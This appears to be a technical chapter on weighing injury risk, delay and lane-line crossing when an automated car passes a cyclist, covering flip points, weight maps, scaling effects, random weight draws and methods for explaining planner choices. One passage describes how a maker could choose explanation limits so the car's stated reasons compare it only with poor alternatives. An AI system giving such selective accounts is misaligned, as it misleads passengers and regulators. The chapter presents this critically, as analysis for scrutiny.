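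They could also challenge the reasons for a particular weight. If a regulator set *p* at 3 cents only because of the danger to oncoming drivers, a critic could object that the injury measure already includes that danger. The regulator would then have to lower *p*, and if it fell below 2 cents, the car would overtake the cyclist instead of staying behind.

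## Testing how far a decision depends on the weights

Suppose one regulator wants each second spent over the solid line to cost 3 cents and another wants 50 cents. At the official prices for injuries and time, the car stays behind the cyclist under either figure, so the two don't need to agree on one for this manoeuvre. A third regulator's figure of 1 cent would change what the car does. A disagreement about a weight matters only where it changes the plan, and an engineer can work out where that happens before the weight is agreed.

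### Flip points

The flip point of a weight is the value at which two plans cost the same. Let $\Delta_j$ be plan C's figure on measure $j$ minus plan A's. The two weighted sums are equal when $\sum_j w_j\Delta_j=0$, so if the other weights stay fixed, the flip point of weight $i$ is

$$w_i^{*}=-\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}w_j\,\Delta_j}{\Delta_i}$$

At the official prices, C's extra risk costs 15 cents and the time it saves is worth 25 cents. C spends five seconds over the line, so the flip point for the line is (25 − 15)/5, or 2 cents per second, as before.

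With no price on crossing the line, C beats A only if an hour is worth more than $10.80 (with an injury at $1.5 million), or if an injury costs less than $2.5 million (with an hour at $18). But if an hour is worth enough or an injury costs little enough, C loses to plan B, in which the car squeezes past the cyclist.

| Price | Figure used | Range in which C wins |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of delay | $18 | $10.80 to $1,836 |
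| One serious injury | $1.5 million | about $14,700 to $2.5 million |
| One second over the line | 0 | 0 to 2 cents |

California's price for an hour ($16.45) and the federal one ($21.80) both lie inside the first range, so choosing between them doesn't change the decision here. The price of an injury matters more, because the $2.8 million figure, which allows for some deaths, lies outside the range for injuries.

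Each range assumes that the other two prices stay fixed. Suppose an injury costs $2 million, an hour $16.45 and a second over the line 1 cent. C still wins if only one of the prices changes to these values. If all three change, C's extra risk and line crossing cost 25 cents and the time it saves is worth 23 cents, so the car stays behind.

Measures have flip points too, and a modeller who tests only the weights would miss them. With the line free and the official prices unchanged, C loses to A if C's true injury risk is above 0.37 per million instead of the estimated 0.30. An error of that size is quite possible, because the estimate comes from a model of other people's movements and a curve fitted to crash reports.

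A wrong weight near a flip point changes the plan but adds little to its cost as the planner calculates it. If the right price of a second over the line is 2.1 cents and the modeller uses 1.9, the car chooses C, which costs half a cent more than A at the right price. If the right price is 30 cents, choosing C costs $1.40 more than A. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) recommends judging learned weights by this kind of loss, because even a small error in the weights can produce a path that is not the best for the user. But the total can hide who is worse off, since the half-cent mistake saves the passenger fifty seconds and raises the cyclist's risk by half.

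A flip point is also easier to ask people about than a weight. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) let users draw traffic rules for a robot that carries materials around an industrial site. The weight of a rule is the time saving at which the user would accept a violation. The program narrowed down the weights by having users choose between two routes at a time, shown with their travel times and the rules they broke, so users never had to state a weight. Within 20 choices, nearly all users had accepted some violation, and the robot's performance had improved by 14 per cent on average. Users' rules also became more alike, which suggests that some of the original disagreement came from not knowing how much the rules slowed the robot.

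### Maps of weights

Only the ratios between weights matter, so two exchange rates describe every set of weights for the cyclist example. One is the number of seconds of delay that count as much as one injury per million, and the other is the number that count as much as one second over the line. On a graph with these rates as its axes, each plan wins in one connected region, and the borders between regions are straight lines of flip points.

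| Worth of one injury per million, in seconds of delay | Plan the car chooses |
|---|---|
| 2 | B, whatever the line costs |
| 10 | C if a second over the line is worth less than 2.4 seconds of delay, otherwise B |
| 100 | C if it is worth less than 8, otherwise A |
| 300 (official prices) | C if it is worth less than 4, otherwise A |
| 600 | A, whatever the line costs |

C's region is a triangle. Its highest point, where all three regions meet, is where an injury per million counts the same as 30.6 seconds of delay and a second over the line counts the same as 9.4. Anyone who thinks a second over the line is worse than 9.4 seconds of delay therefore rejects C, whatever they think about injuries. Two people whose weights fall in the same region choose the same plan, so they don't need to agree on the weights for this manoeuvre.

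Some software draws such maps. *From Information to Choice* (2023), a review of visual tools for decision makers, describes WeightLifter, which has a triangular display of how sensitive a result is to changes in the weights. Only seven of the tools in the review showed users' preferences in full, although most showed all the options and criteria.

Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, train a program to drive a simulated lorry under many different weights. They choose the next weights to train on by looking at the corners of such a map, because the largest possible gain from a new policy always lies at one of them. For the same reason, a newly proposed plan can be tested quickly by checking only the corners, including the outer ones where a single measure has all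 the weight, since a plan that wins at none of them cannot win anywhere else on the map.

Plan D fails this test because the measures are added, and no weighted sum selects it. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) proposes minimising the largest weighted measure instead, which can select any non-dominated plan if the weights are suitable. If the weights make each of D's three figures count as 1, D scores 1, B and C score 1.67 and A scores 7.5, so D is selected for its lowest score. A map of weights therefore holds only for one way of combining the measures.

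### Showing the plans without choosing

An engineer can also leave the weights unset and show people the non-dominated plans. Pathare and colleagues did this for their lorry. They tried 500 evenly spaced sets of weights, ran each resulting policy for five trips on a simulated motorway, and plotted the driver's pay against the cost of energy, both in euros, for the non-dominated policies. A haulage company can use the plot to see how much a faster trip costs in energy and pick a policy without retraining the program.

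They left out every policy that had a collision. An early crash ends the trip and keeps pay and energy costs low, so a plot of those two costs alone would have made crashing look economical. But five trips are too few to establish that a policy is safe. A policy that crashes on one trip in twenty has a 77 per cent chance of completing five without a crash.

Showing people the plans is workable when they have time to look at them and the right to choose one. A haulage company has both. A car behind a cyclist has to act within seconds, and its passenger has no special right to decide how much risk the cyclist should bear.

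### The scaling trap

When nobody can defend a particular set of weights, equal weights look like the neutral choice. Injuries and seconds have different units, so modellers often rescale each measure first, giving 0 to the best plan on the list and 1 to the worst:

$$\tilde m_i(\pi)=\frac{m_i(\pi)-\min_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

For the four plans, equal weights on the rescaled measures give these totals, where lower is better:

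| Plan | Injuries | Delay | Line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| C | 0.056 | 0.091 | 1 | 1.146 |
| D | 0.556 | 0.055 | 0.6 | 1.210 |

A and B tie for best because each is worst on one criterion and best on all the others. A is the slowest plan on the list, and B is the most dangerous. The tie doesn't depend on how bad an injury or a minute of delay is, so A and B would still tie if A took ten minutes.

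We can now add a plan E, in which the car crosses the line with a wide gap and then stays in the wrong lane longer than it needs to. E has 0.3 injuries per million, 12 seconds of delay and 20 seconds over the line. C dominates E, so no sensible planner would choose E. But adding E raises the longest time over the line from 5 seconds to 20, so C's rescaled figure for the line falls from 1 to 0.25 and its total falls to 0.396. A and B stay at 1.000, so C has the lowest total by a wide margin.

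Adding plan E changed the exchange rate between time over the line and delay. With equal weights, a second over the line had been worth 55/5 = 11 seconds of delay, which is above C's limit of 9.4. With E included, it was worth 55/20 = 2.75 seconds, which is below that limit. Whoever writes the program that proposes candidate plans can therefore change the decision without changing a weight, possibly by accident. A car that draws up a new list of candidates several times a second would also change its exchange rates that often.

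The modeller can avoid the trap by keeping the natural units and stating the weights as exchange rates, or by fixing the ends of each scale before the planner produces any plans. At the official prices, E costs more than C and does not affect the choice between A and C.

### Drawing weights at random

Another way to avoid picking weights is to try a great many and count how often each plan wins. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) describes the standard method, known as SMAA. A program draws sets of weights, ranks the options under each, and reports two indices. The rank acceptability index is the share of draws in which an option takes a given place, such as first. The pairwise winning index is the share in which one option beats another. In *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision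 aiding* (2024), a dean compares students using 100,000 draws and treats one student as better than another only if the pairwise winning index passes a threshold above one half.

If the program draws weights for the four plans' rescaled measures at random, with every combination equally likely, A comes first in 37 per cent of draws, B in 38 and C in 26, while D never comes first. (These shares, like those below, are rounded.) The program can also report the average of the weights that put a plan first. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) uses this average to describe the kind of preference that supports an option. For C, the average weights are 46 per cent for injuries, 44 per cent for delay and 10 per cent for the line. People can then recognise their own view in a description instead of having to supply numbers.

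It is tempting to read 26 per cent as the probability that C is the right plan, or as the share of people who would choose it. It is neither, because the program drew the weights and nobody holds them. The figure also depends on the scale of the measures, even though every draw is "uniform":

| Scale of the measures | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries per million, and seconds | 2% | 92% | 6% |
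| Injuries per billion, and seconds | 70% | 1% | 30% |
| Rescaled over plans A to D | 37% | 38% | 26% |
| Rescaled over plans A to E | 22% | 24% | 54% |

Counting injuries per million makes the most dangerous plan win nine times out of ten, because in most draws an injury per million then counts for less than half a minute of delay. Including the pointless plan E doubles plan C's share.

Arcidiacono and colleagues object to the uniform assumption for a related reason, which is that some sets of weights may be more probable than others. They start from the decision maker's comparisons between plans and discard every set of weights that contradicts them. If someone prefers A to B, half the draws for the first four plans are discarded. Among the remaining draws, A wins 74 per cent, C wins 26 per cent and B never wins. Arcidiacono and colleagues then find a reference set of weights that fits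 the comparisons and give other sets less probability the further they are from it.

A modeller can also draw the weights at random from the range that the evidence supports. In one such test, the price of an injury varies between $1.5 million and $2.8 million and the price of a second over the line between 0 and 4 cents, while an hour is fixed at $18. C is the best plan in 19 per cent of draws and A in the rest. If a second over the line is priced at no more than 2 cents, C's share rises to 38 per cent. The choice between A and C depends on the assumed range, but B is never the best plan in either case, so someone who disputes the prices within these ranges can still accept that the car should not squeeze past.

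### A real cyclist and three interests

Suryana and colleagues apply a map of weights to a real case. A Tesla using "Full Self-Driving" software stayed behind a cyclist on a road with double solid lines, while a human driver overtook illegally. In their simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a two-lane road with 3.5-metre lanes, a 30 km/h speed limit and no oncoming traffic.

Three agents have a stake in the manoeuvre, each with one concern. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants room and does not want a car close behind for long. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or keep following. Each agent $i$ gives each trajectory $T$ a score $S_i(T)$ between 0 and 1, and the total is

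$$S(T)=B(\mathbf w)\sum_i w_i\,S_i(T)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and set how much each agent counts. With equal weights, the small gap scores highest and following scores lowest. When Suryana and colleagues varied the weights, the small gap scored highest where the driver counted most, the large gap where the cyclist did, and following where the policymaker did. They list no region of weights where the medium gap scores highest. Like plan D, it seems to be a compromise that no weighting favours. Small changes in the weights sometimes switched the car abruptly from one trajectory to another. Any weighted sum over a short list of plans behaves this way, because the scores change gradually but the car cannot mix two trajectories.

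$B$ is the balance factor mentioned earlier. With $n$ agents and ideal weights $w_i^*$, here one third each, its formula is

$$B=\left(1-\frac{\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_i(w_i-w_i^*)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2}}\right)\cdot\min_i\frac{w_i}{w_i^*}$$

The factor $B$ does not depend on the trajectory, so it cannot change the order of the four scores. Adjusting it therefore cannot help when a change of weights does not produce the intended decision, although Suryana and colleagues suggest doing so. The factor's one visible effect is at the edges of the map, where an agent has no weight. There $B$ is zero and all four trajectories tie at zero. Somebody who cares only about the law gets no recommendation, even though the sum without $B$ would clearly favour following.

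For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the printed formula gives $B=0.404$, but Suryana and colleagues report 0.487. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2}$ gives their figure. This slip does not affect which trajectory ranks first, because the divisor is the same for every trajectory.

The shape of the scores has a larger influence. The cyclist's score falls by only 18 per cent for each metre of missing room, because the formula multiplies it by $e^{-0.2}$. With a constant of 1 instead of 0.2, it would fall by 63 per cent. The slow fall helps explain why the smallest gap wins even when the cyclist's score has equal weight. The sensitivity test varied the weights and not this constant, so it does not show how much the result depends on the constant.

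When the car considers overtaking also depends on a threshold. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) simulates the same situation with a car that looks for a new trajectory once an agent's score falls below 0.7. The driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook and reached its goal in 18 seconds instead of 35. A lower threshold would have kept the car behind the cyclist for longer, whatever the weights.

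Experts' weights seem to be far from the policymaker's corner of the map. Only one of the experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said explicitly that the car should follow the cyclist. These experts specialize in automated driving and may give less weight to keeping to the line than people in the oncoming lane do.

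### Planners that have no weights

Some experimental systems let a vision-language model, a program that takes in images and text and produces text, decide what the car should do. Such a model has no list of weights to vary, but a tester can vary the situation and see when the decision changes. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) did this for the cyclist on the road with double lines, using three GPT-4.1 models, which newer models had already superseded.

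Without further guidance, the models never overtook in 30 runs of each set-up. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues then added 13 considerations from expert interviews to the instructions, such as safety, legality and efficiency. The largest model then overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the instructions also had it reason step by step. The high rate partly reflects how the researchers chose the instructions, because they kept those that best matched the majority view among the experts, which was to overtake.

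Next they added an oncoming car and tested 120 combinations of circumstances, 30 times each. In a statistical model fitted to the results, with the other circumstances at their baseline, the chance of overtaking was 12 per cent when the oncoming car was 1.7 seconds from a collision and 74 per cent when it was 8.5 seconds away. A vehicle waiting behind raised the chance from 12 to 35 per cent. Contrary to the usual way of weighing delay against risk, a passenger in a hurry lowered the chance to 6 per cent, and the time already spent behind the cyclist had no significant effect.

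The length of the explanation affected the decision as much as the traffic did. In one comparison with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the model overtook in 93 per cent of runs when its explanation could be any length and in none when the explanation had to be brief. With no other traffic, requiring a brief explanation raised the rate from 77 to 97 per cent. A request for a shorter explanation should not change what the car does, so a test of such a planner has to vary irrelevant circumstances as well as relevant ones.

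### Different behaviour behind nearly equal scores

All these tests compare plans by their scores, so they can't detect differences the scores leave out. Suppose the car can carry out plan C either by hanging back and pulling out early or by driving up to the cyclist's back wheel and swerving. If both options have the same injury risk, delay and time over the line, they have the same flip points, and the planner may pick either.

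Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, developed a way to find such pairs. They record 50 runs of every non-dominated policy. A neural network maps each recording to a point, placing similar sequences of movements close together, and the average of a policy's points represents its behaviour. The program then compares neighbouring policies and flags pairs with similar scores but very different behaviour. A person watches recordings of those pairs.

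In the simplest example, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, with treasures on both sides of the map. Two policies with nearly the same scores can send the submarine in opposite directions. The direction would matter a great deal if the left side were another country's waters and the measures did not account for that. In a harder test with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, policies 50 and 51 of 160 had similar scores, but one made the robot lunge forward with large, abrupt movements, while the other kept it upright and moving smoothly.

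For the hopping robot, the overall agreement between closeness in score and closeness in behaviour was about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This high average hid the pair that looked so different, so each flagged pair needs to be examined individually. The method cannot establish whether a difference matters. Mone and colleagues leave that to people who know the setting, who may conclude that the planner needs another measure.

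### What a builder should publish

A company that publishes only its weights tells outsiders little, since the same weights can be decisive in one situation and irrelevant in another. For a fixed set of test situations, it should publish:

- the non-dominated plans, with each measure in its natural unit and a margin of error;
- the exchange rates, limits and thresholds in use, where they come from, and how the planner scales its measures;
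- the nearest flip points, and the plan that takes over at each;
- the results of any random draws, together with the ranges and probabilities behind them;
- recordings of plans that have nearly equal scores but behave differently.

If each second over the line is priced at 1 cent, the entry for the cyclist could read: "The car chooses C. It would choose A if a second over the line cost more than 2 cents, an hour cost less than $14.40, an injury cost more than $2 million, or C's risk were above 0.33 per million. It would choose B if an injury cost less than about $44,000 or an hour cost more than $1,800." A cycling organisation could see from this that the price of time over the line and the risk estimate are worth contesting, and that the danger of B is not in dispute.

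Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could examine a car's trade-offs during type approval without seeing its source code. Published flip points would make this practical, because an inspector could set up situations on either side of a flip point and check that the car changes its plan where the company says it does. The inspector should choose some of the situations, since a company could otherwise publish only those in which all reasonable weights produce the same plan.

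## Producing the explanation

An inspector can work with flip points and exchange rates, but a passenger who asks why the car stayed behind the cyclist needs an answer in a few sentences. Sukkerd and colleagues describe a method that produces this kind of explanation from the same model the planner uses. It compares the chosen plan with a few non-dominated alternatives and reports what each would gain and lose.

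### From a plan to a sentence

The method has three steps:

1. The program calculates each measure of the chosen plan separately, and how much each one adds to the total cost.
2. For each measure, it demands a better value and solves the planning problem again, looking for the best plan that meets the demand.
3. For each alternative it finds, it fills in a fixed sentence form. If no plan does better on a measure, it reports that the chosen plan already has the best possible value.

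The sentence form first gives the improvements the alternative would bring, then the alternative itself, then what would get worse, with amounts for each gain and loss. It ends by repeating the gains and losses without amounts and saying that the gains are not worth the losses, which is the reason for the choice. The modeller supplies ordinary words for each measure, so the program can write "expected number of collisions" instead of a variable name. The alternative appears as a drawing, such as a route on a map.

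The program finds at most one alternative for each measure, and often fewer, because the same plan can be the alternative for more than one measure. For example, if a second over the line costs 1 cent, the car chooses plan C and crosses with a wide gap. Only plan A has a lower injury risk, so it is the first alternative. If the program requires less time over the line, it finds A again, because A costs less than B or D. If it requires a delay of at most 9 seconds, it finds D. The passenger therefore hears about two alternatives, A and D.

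### The constrained optimisation

To find an alternative that improves measure $i$, the program first changes the cost function to

$$C^{(i)}(s,a)=\sum_{j\ne i}k_j\,C_j(s,a)+k_i'\,C_i(s,a)$$

Here $C_j(s,a)$ is the amount of measure $j$, suitably scaled, that action $a$ adds in state $s$, and $k_j$ is its weight. Measure $i$, the one to be improved, gets a much smaller weight, $k_i'$, because a constraint will guarantee its improvement and planning can prioritize keeping the other measures low. When two plans differ only in measure $i$, the small weight makes the planner pick the better one, such as a 10-second plan over a 20-second plan when both satisfy the constraint.

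The planner then has to find numbers $x_{sa}$, the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. In its main lines, the problem is

$$\min_x\ \sum_{s,a}x_{sa}\,C^{(i)}(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x_{sa}-\sum_{s',a}x_{s'a}\,P(s\mid s',a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{at the start}\\ 0 & \text{in every other state before the goal}\end{cases}$$

$$\frac{x_{sa}}{X}\le\Delta_{sa},\qquad \sum_a\Delta_{sa}\le 1,\qquad \Delta_{sa}\in\{0,1\}$$

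$$\sum_{s,a}x_{sa}\,QA_i(s,a)\le\theta_i$$

The first line is the expected total cost. The next keeps the numbers consistent: a policy must leave each state as often as it enters it, except that it leaves the start one extra time. For the car that follows the cyclist in steps of ten seconds, with a five-in-six chance of still being behind the cyclist after each step, this gives $x-\tfrac56x=1$. So $x=6$, and six steps of ten seconds make the 60 seconds of delay in the table. (A further condition, left out here, makes sure that the policy reaches the goal.)

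The third line allows only one action in each state by letting at most one of the switches $\Delta_{sa}$ be on per state. $X$ is a constant at least as large as any $x_{sa}$, so the condition forces $x_{sa}$ to zero when its switch is off and has no effect when it is on. One of the two programs in Sukkerd and colleagues' paper has a sum over states in this condition, evidently by mistake, since the other has a sum over actions. The last line is the demand that the expected amount of measure $i$, which $QA_i$ gives for each step, not exceed the limit $\theta_i$.

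Without the switches, the planner could mix plans at random. Suppose $p$, the price of a second over the line, is 5 cents. Plan A then costs 60 cents in total, C costs 75 cents, D costs $1.99 and B about $3.03, so the car follows the cyclist. If the expected delay must be at most 30 seconds, the cheapest option is to carry out C with a probability of 60 per cent and A otherwise, which gives an average delay of 30 seconds. Sukkerd and colleagues exclude such mixtures because the agent carries out the decision only once, and because a plan without randomness is simpler to describe. The switches make the computation harder, since problems with on-off variables generally take longer to solve.

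### Two explanations for following the cyclist

With $p$ at 5 cents and plan A chosen, only the delay can improve, because no plan has a lower injury risk or spends less time over the line. If the program demands a delay of at most 30 seconds, plans B, C and D all qualify, and C is the cheapest on the other two measures. The explanation then reads:

> The car is following the cyclist, with an expected delay of 60 seconds. The injury risk and the time over the line are already as low as possible. The car could save 50 seconds by crossing the line and leaving a wide gap, but this would add 0.1 serious injuries per million such manoeuvres and 5 seconds over the line. The planner rejected this plan because the time saved is not worth the added risk and time over the line.

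If the program demands a delay of at most 9 seconds, C no longer qualifies, and D is cheaper than B. The first two sentences stay the same, and the rest becomes:

> The car could save 52 seconds by partly crossing the line, but this would add 1.0 serious injuries per million such manoeuvres and 3 seconds over the line. The planner rejected this plan because the time saved is not worth the added risk and time over the line.

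Both explanations are accurate, and both compare the same plan with an alternative that would save about the same amount of time, but they leave very different impressions. In the first, the car gives up 25 cents' worth of time to avoid 40 cents' worth of risk and line crossing. A passenger could reasonably disagree with that choice, and the car would cross the line if an hour were worth more than $28.80 instead of $18, or if there were a second passenger. In the second, the car gives up 26 cents' worth of time to avoid $1.65 in other costs, a trade-off hardly anyone would object to.

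| Delay the program allows | Alternative | Worth of time saved | Cost of added risk and time over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 59 seconds | C | $0.25 | $0.40 |
| 8 to just under 10 seconds | D | $0.26 | $1.65 |
| 5 to just under 8 seconds | B | $0.275 | $2.70 |
| Less than 5 seconds | none | – | – |

A company that wants to look cautious can therefore set a strict limit so that its cars' explanations compare the chosen plan only with bad ones. D is an especially poor comparison, since the planner wouldn't choose it under any weights. A passenger who thinks time matters more than the planner assumed is asking for C or B. To prevent such selective comparisons, a regulator could require every explanation to include the plan with the next lowest total cost, here C, and to give the difference, here 15 cents. The fixed sentence form uses "not worth" whether the difference is 15 cents or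 $1.39.

When there are many possible plans and the required improvement is very small, such as a saving of one second, the alternative may hardly differ from the chosen plan, and the user would learn little from comparing them. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a larger improvement but letting a plan fall short of it, with a penalty, as long as it does no worse than the chosen plan on that measure.

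In the cyclist example, this also helps when the limit is too strict. With a limit of 9 seconds, C misses by only one second. If the penalty for each second over the limit is between 0.8 cents and $1.25, the program still returns C. With a lower penalty it returns A, the plan it was supposed to find an alternative to, and with a higher one it returns D. Sukkerd and colleagues leave the choice of limit and penalty open, but mention that the user could supply the limit, for example by asking "Could we have got past within half a minute?"

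### Other questions, other explanations

Gains and losses answer only one of the questions people ask about a plan. Researchers have developed other forms of explanation for other questions.

| Question | What the explanation contains |
|---|---|
| What did the plan give up, and for what? | Gains and losses compared with an alternative the program finds |
| Would my own plan have been permissible? | The user's alternative, tested under an ethical principle |
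| Why this action at this moment? | The expected cost or reward of each action, split into named parts |
| Was the other option impossible, or only less attractive? | Beliefs, goals and valuings |
| What speaks for this action, and what defeats the others? | Arguments and counterarguments |
| What would other weights have produced? | Groups of similar plans, and the weights that lead to them |
| Which movements serve which objective? | Stretches of behaviour, and the effect of leaving them out |

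### Testing the user's own alternative

A user may care more about whether an alternative plan is ethical than about how many seconds it would save. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020) let the user name both the alternative and an ethical principle for judging it. In their example, a robot wants its elderly owner, Frank, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that it will be scrapped unless he stays healthy. The modeller has marked lying as bad in itself and begging as neutral. Under deontology, the program reports that the plan with the lie is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that the plan with begging is permissible because begging him is not bad.

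Krarup and colleagues apply a later version of the method to the trolley problem, using three principles. This version turns the user's question into a new planning problem, with the alternative as one constraint and the principle as another. For deontology, the program deletes every bad action from the model. For the do-no-harm principle, which forbids a plan to cause a bad outcome, it records which bad facts the plan's own actions have produced and requires that none of them hold at the end. For utilitarianism, it checks the conceivable end states from best to worst until it finds one that a plan can reach. That can take a long time, because even twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million end states.

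If no plan satisfies both the principle and the user's request, the program drops the principle and solves the problem again. It can then show the user the plan they asked for and explain why it is impermissible. Suppose the system follows the do-no-harm principle and recommends leaving the lever alone, and the user asks why it doesn't recommend pulling it. No plan that includes pulling the lever satisfies the principle, so the program plans without the principle and explains that pulling the lever would cause one person's death, whereas doing nothing would not cause the five deaths.

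The user can repeat the question under utilitarianism. The answer is then that doing nothing is permissible under the do-no-harm principle, and that pulling the lever is permissible under utilitarianism because saving five lives is better than saving one. This answer applies a different principle to each plan, so the user does not learn that doing nothing fails under utilitarianism. A fair comparison would apply both principles to both plans.

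If a plan contains two bad actions, the program names both. Either is enough to make the plan impermissible, and a user who hears about only one might remove it and expect the plan to pass. For example, if a modeller has marked both speeding and crossing a solid line as bad, and the car does both while overtaking, the explanation must mention both.

Since the user picks the principle, it may not be the one the planner used. The planner may have followed the cyclist because plan A was 15 cents cheaper than C. A passenger who chooses deontology would still learn that C is impermissible because crossing the line is bad. That explanation is correct under the passenger's principle, but it gives the wrong idea of how the car decides.

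### Explaining a single action

A plan may contain hundreds of actions, and a user may ask about just one of them. A program that learns from rewards usually predicts a single number for each action, the total reward to expect after taking it. In reward decomposition, which Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues described in 2019, the program predicts each named part of the reward separately. With costs instead of rewards, and $Q_i(s,a)$ for the expected amount of measure $i$ after action $a$ in state $s$, the total is

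$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

The program explains why the car kept following instead of pulling out by subtracting each part of one action's cost from the same part of the other's. With $p$ at 5 cents, following saves 15 cents in injury risk and 25 cents in time over the line, but costs 25 cents in delay.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also propose a shorter form, which gives only the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. At 5 cents a second, the line alone equals the delay but doesn't outweigh it, so the explanation must also include the injury risk. At 6 cents, the line alone outweighs the delay, so the short form would leave out safety even though the planner counted it. Sukkerd and colleagues point out that reward decomposition explains the trade-offs of each action individually, while their own method explains those of a whole policy.

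The user can't tell from these numbers whether an alternative was available. Winikoff and colleagues distinguish available from unavailable alternatives for agents programmed with beliefs, goals and valuings. The program stores the agent's options as a tree, in which a goal branches into alternative ways of reaching it, each with a condition that must hold. For example, an academic visiting another university can get free but bad coffee from a kitchen if a staff card is available, good coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or very good coffee from a shop if he has money.

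When the program explains a choice between such options, it gives the condition that made the chosen option possible, the conditions that ruled out others, and a preference among the remaining options. If Ann is away, for example, the program explains that the agent went to the shop because it had money, Ann was not in her office, and it preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. The program can also state which later step an action prepared for, as when the agent pays in order to get the coffee, and which options the agent had already tried without success.

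In the cyclist example, this form would be useful when a lorry is approaching. The explanation would be that the lorry ruled out crossing the line, and that the planner ranked following the cyclist above squeezing past. The passenger would understand that the car might cross the line when the road is clear. A comparison of gains and losses could only show that following was better than squeezing past, because the planner would not have had plan C on its list.

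Argument-based explanations also use conditions and preferences, to show how the case for one action defeats the case for another. Liao and colleagues apply this to the eldercare robot described earlier. In their example, the robot's battery is full and the patient has refused medication after a reminder. Every action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument in its favour. Reminding the patient again and trying to engage them satisfy no duty, so they get none. Whenever the robot's learned principle ranks one action above another, the higher-ranked action provides an argument against the other.

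| Action | Readiness | Avoiding harm | Good to the patient | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn that an overseer will hear of it | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for another task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Nothing defeats the argument for warning the patient, so the robot gives the warning. It rejects charging because the harm a warning prevents matters more than readiness, even though the warning restricts the patient's autonomy. Both actions serve the patient's good equally badly, so the explanation omits that duty.

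Liao and colleagues also use arguments to establish the facts. In a second case, the robot's sensors indicate that the battery is both low and full. The full reading would normally be a reason to disbelieve the low one, but the sensors also indicate that the battery is abnormal, which defeats that argument. The robot concludes that the battery is low and can explain why. None of the methods above would reveal that a plan depended on a doubtful sensor reading.

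But the explanation ends at the learned principle. If the patient's daughter asks why preventing harm should outweigh autonomy, the program can only output a rule with minimum scores for each duty. That rule was learned from cases on which ethicists agreed, and citing those cases would answer her better. Liao and colleagues leave the connection between the principle and its cases to future work.

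### Explaining many plans at once

People who set the weights need to see what other weights would have produced. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Quality Attribute Tradeoffs in Automated Planning for Self-Adaptive Systems*, summarise many plans at once. Their robot crosses a map of 69 locations and 194 connections, some of them obstructed, while trying to save time, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. They ran the planner with evenly spread sets of weights, which gave 215 plans, then used standard statistical methods to simplify the result.

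The first method finds a few combinations of variables along which the plans differ most. The top two accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation, so a two-dimensional plot of the plans leaves out about a quarter of it. The second method groups similar plans. It produced four groups, which the researchers named by hand: plans that avoid collisions (35 per cent), plans that avoid intruding (34 per cent), fast plans (18 per cent) and balanced plans (13 per cent).

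Finally, a program learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the weights that predicts what the robot will do at a given place. The plans differ greatly at location 11, a private area. If the weight on avoiding intrusion is high and the weight on avoiding collisions is low, the robot goes from there to a public area. With weights of 0.3 for intrusion, 0.3 for collisions and 0.4 for time, it goes to another private area. If the weight on time is high and the weight on intrusion is low, it avoids location 11.

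Such a summary helps an engineer find the decisions that depend most on the weights without reading 215 plans. But the size of a group does not show how many people would want such a plan, as with weights drawn at random. The scaling trap can also affect the thresholds. Wohlrab and colleagues divide each measure by its worst value in their small introductory example, so adding a useless route to the map could change the robot's choice, as plan E did for the car.

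Groups of plans show which weights go with which behaviour, but not which part of the behaviour brings the benefit. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, try to find out by removing parts of it. They study programs that have learned to control simulated robots with two objectives, for example speed and saving energy. For a given set of weights, the method works as follows:

1. Record 25 runs of the program, and cut them into overlapping stretches of 20 time steps.
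2. Sort the stretches into clusters of similar behaviour.
3. Train a copy of the program on all the recordings, and further copies on recordings with one cluster left out.
4. Compare how well the copies do on each objective.

The clearest result came from a two-legged running robot with equal weights on speed and energy. Without one of the clusters, the copy's score for speed rose by 34 per cent and its score for saving energy fell by 15 per cent. That cluster therefore seems to contain the behaviour that saves energy, and recordings show the robot taking small, slow hops. Leaving out a cluster of long strides had the opposite effect: speed fell by 29 per cent and energy saving improved by 11. (The discussion at the end of the paper reverses the first result, but the table of results and the recordings agree with each other.)

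Rajapakse and colleagues summarise each cluster's influence on the trade-off in one score. If $\Delta R^1$ and $\Delta R^2$ are the relative losses on the two objectives when the cluster is missing, the score is

$$\left|w_1\,\Delta R^1-w_2\,\Delta R^2\right|$$

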